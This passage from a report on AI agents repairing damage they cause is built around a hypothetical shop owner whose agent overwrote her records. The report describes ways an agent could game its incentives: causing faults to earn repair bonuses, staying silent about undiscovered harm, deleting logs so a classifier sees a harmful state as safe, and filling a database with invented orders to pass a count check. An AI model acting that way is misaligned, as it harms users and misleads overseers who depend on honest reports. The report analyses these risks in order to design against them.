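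It also describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a person. The baseline is how well things would go if the agent handed over every decision. This baseline would suit Mara's case better than inaction, because she or an engineer would presumably have noticed that the agent was about to overwrite live records.

Most of the experiments took place in gridworlds, simple simulations made of squares. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that existing impact measures depend on observing the state of the world, which an agent working across email, banks and websites can't fully do. Language models may make part of the problem easier, since a model can probably tell from Mara's request which changes are part of the task, though her agent still overwrote the records.

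Inaction isn't always safe either. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. An agent that halts halfway through copying a database could likewise leave both the old and new systems unusable.

### When repairs earn a reward

If an agent receives a bonus for each repair, and the bonus exceeds the penalty for the original damage, the agent can increase its total reward by causing faults and fixing them. Even without intending to cause faults, a system trained this way could become careless, because its mistakes, once repaired, would not lower its total reward.

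The simplest protection is to deduct points from the agent for any increase in Mara's loss and add points at the same rate for any decrease. The agent then loses 1,200 points for overwriting orders worth $1,200 and earns 1,200 for recovering them, so it gains nothing by causing damage and repairing it. Naiff and Goel describe an earlier proposal of this kind, in which the total penalty depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. But the agent would then lose no points overall for two days without records, as long as the records were eventually restored. A penalty for each hour the damage lasts would correct that.

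Hidden harm is harder to deal with because training that deducts points only for harm people discover rewards the agent for staying silent, much as a deployer benefits from silence when it pays only the users who notice a mistake. If people discover a quarter of the harm and the agent loses 100 points each time, silence loses it 25 points on average, so the deduction for an honest report has to be smaller than that. But if reports earn a bonus, the agent has a reason to cause small harms in order to report them.

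The agent may also be able to influence what counts as harm. In the harm-recovery study, a separate classifier labels each state as harmful or safe. If a real classifier relied on logs the agent could edit, the agent might make a harmful state look safe by deleting them. The classifier should therefore use records outside the agent's control, such as Mara's payment receipts.

An agent can also substitute something easier for a real repair. If a program checks only that the restored database has the right number of orders, the agent could fill the gaps with invented ones. If a user's acceptance closes a complaint, the agent could offer a $20 credit before she knows that her files are recoverable. A designer can reduce these problems by checking repairs against independent evidence and treating the user's measured loss as unresolved until she gets her data back or knowingly accepts something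 else.

Selecting from many plans carries a related risk, because the scoring model may overrate the winning plan. This is probably a modest problem with ten plans, but it could grow if the agent generated thousands. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites two theoretical models in which optimizing too hard leads to harmful results.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that recovery tools could reduce companies' incentive to prevent harm. A deployer that can undo most mistakes within an hour may spend less on testing, which is reasonable when the risk is lost formatting but not when it is leaked medical records.

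### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. It tells them to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate.

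OpenAI treats poor execution of a correctly understood task as a separate risk. The model can reduce the damage by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. If it can't follow an instruction, it should say so. But asking about every detail would defeat the purpose of an agent, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

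In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, but thinks rules make most sense where errors are serious enough that people need to be able to predict what the model will do. Deleting a shop's only backup seems a good candidate for a rule.

Two of their examples apply to repairs. If a user asks for code that passes its tests and the model can't find a good general solution, it should tell the user instead of writing code that works only for those tests. Filling a database with invented orders would be the same kind of cheating. And if the model notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them. Similarly, an agent restoring Mara's orders should tell her about a pricing error it finds without changing any prices.

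These instructions would have helped on Monday, and they would help Mara get an honest account on Wednesday. They don't settle whether the agent should then rebuild the old system or finish the new one. The deployer has to settle that, and it can, because under OpenAI's document its instructions take priority over the user's when the two conflict, within limits that OpenAI sets. If the deployer wants Mara to choose her remedy, it should tell the agent so.

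Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, which is another reason for a deployer to back up its most important rules with permissions.

### A decision procedure

The following procedure is original to this report and based on the legal reasons that still apply to an AI agent. No court or developer has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

1. **Stop the loss from growing.** The agent ends the harmful process at a safe point and suspends any routine job that could delete a backup. The law expects even the injured person to take reasonable steps to limit a loss, so whoever caused it can hardly do less.
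2. **Preserve the records.** It copies the damaged files, the backups and the log to a place where it can't change them. This protects the user's evidence and keeps every remedy available.
3. **Report.** It tells the user and the deployer what it changed, what it can and can't recover itself, and how long each option will remain open. It says when it isn't sure.
4. **Offer the user the choice.** It gives her the realistic options with their timing, risks and effect on her, and doesn't rank them by what they cost the deployer. She chooses because the loss is hers.
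5. **Repair where proportionate.** It works on a copy, within its authority, and something other than the agent checks the result before it goes live. If the repair is too expensive, the user still has a claim for what she has lost.
6. **Escalate claims for money.** A person assesses them, because the agent works for the company that would pay. The agent itself pays at most a small fixed sum toward the claim, if the deployer allows it.

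The agent can take the first two steps without asking the user's permission, provided it stays within the access she has already granted, because these steps don't rule out anything she might want. It must not delay the third until it has a complete diagnosis, because a short message within minutes is more useful to her than a full explanation days later.

For the fifth step, one can write an objective that combines the two approaches. Among the repairs that satisfy the other steps, the agent or engineer chooses the one with the lowest

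w × (expected loss against b) + (cost of repair)

The baseline, b, is the position the user has chosen. The loss counts only shortfalls from b, and w is the most the deployer should spend, in dollars, to save the user one dollar. With w = 1, the deployer would never spend more on a repair than the repair is worth to her. The German limit for repairing cars corresponds to w = 1.3. A weight above 1 seems fair because the user did not choose to bear the loss, and estimates of her loss will often miss something she cares about.

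### Mara chooses

Suppose the deployer can spend $300 to rebuild the old system, with every order, by Wednesday night, or have its engineers work on the new system, with a 60% chance of finishing by Friday. The second option would cost the deployer $900, including the orders and a return to the old system if the attempt failed. The delay would also cost Mara $200 in cancelled orders. With w = 1.3, the scores are as follows (lower is better).

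| What Mara asks for | Rebuild the old system | Try to finish the move |
|---|---|---|
| The new system in time for the sale | $5,500 | $3,240 |
| The old system, working as before | $300 | $1,160 |

If the sale matters most to her, the rebuild scores 1.3 × $4,000 + $300 = $5,500, because it gives up the whole profit. Trying to finish scores 1.3 × ($200 + 40% of $4,000) + $900 = $3,240, and is the better option as long as its chance of success is above about 17%. If she mainly wants a working shop on Thursday, the rebuild is clearly better.

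The agent could calculate all of this and still not know which row applies, so it has to ask Mara. Someone other than the agent should estimate the 60%. Mara should not lose her claim for the missed sale just because she chose the rebuild, since the agent's mistake forced that choice on her. A person at the deployer should assess that claim.

### A user who can't be reached

Suppose that Mara is on a long flight and won't see messages until Thursday afternoon. The law has dealt with people who must look after someone else's property without instructions. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived by train and nobody collected it. The railway company put it in a stable, and the court let the company recover the cost from the owner. A broader rule in German law requires anyone who manages another person's affairs without being asked to follow that person's interests and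 actual or presumed wishes.

An agent should likewise do what can't wait, prefer steps Mara can reverse, and leave the rest for her. It can rebuild the old system on a copy while keeping the damaged files. It should also work out the latest time the engineers could start on the new system and still finish by Friday, then try her other contact details and anyone she has named to act for her.

If nobody has answered by then, a person at the deployer should decide. The best evidence of Mara's wishes is probably her request on Monday, when she asked for the move because of the sale. If she has already advertised the sale, the case for trying to finish the move is stronger. If nobody at the deployer is available either, the agent should put the old system back into service, because a wrong guess about the new one could do more damage.

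The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent books a ticket for the wrong day. Suppose it notices the mistake at 10 p.m., while the user is asleep, and free cancellation ends at midnight. If a seat on the right day is available within the price she approved, the agent can buy it and cancel the wrong ticket. If the right seat costs $150 more than she approved, the agent should usually cancel the wrong ticket to save her money, and ask her in the morning before buying the new one.

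### A harmed customer

Finally, suppose the faulty move also sent 40 of Mara's customers a message cancelling their orders. One customer had ordered a lamp and has since bought the same lamp elsewhere. If the agent restores every order automatically, that customer will pay for a second lamp she doesn't want. Naiff and Goel identify this danger in reversing changes that other people have relied on.

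Mara can decide what happens to her own system, but not whether this customer still wants a lamp. The agent should tell Mara and the deployer about the 40 messages, put the affected orders on hold, and prepare a correction that lets each customer reinstate the order or get a refund. Mara should normally send it, because the customers dealt with her and may not know the deployer exists. She may want to change the wording, but the agent should not help her charge people for orders they believe she has cancelled.

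Another customer may have paid $60 extra to get a replacement gift in time for a birthday. The agent has no authority to settle that claim. A court might hold Mara responsible because she had a contract with the customer. The customer would find it much harder to win a direct claim against the deployer for a purely financial loss. A person should therefore assess the customer's claim. If Mara pays the customer the $60, that payment becomes part of her loss, and she can ask the deployer to cover it.
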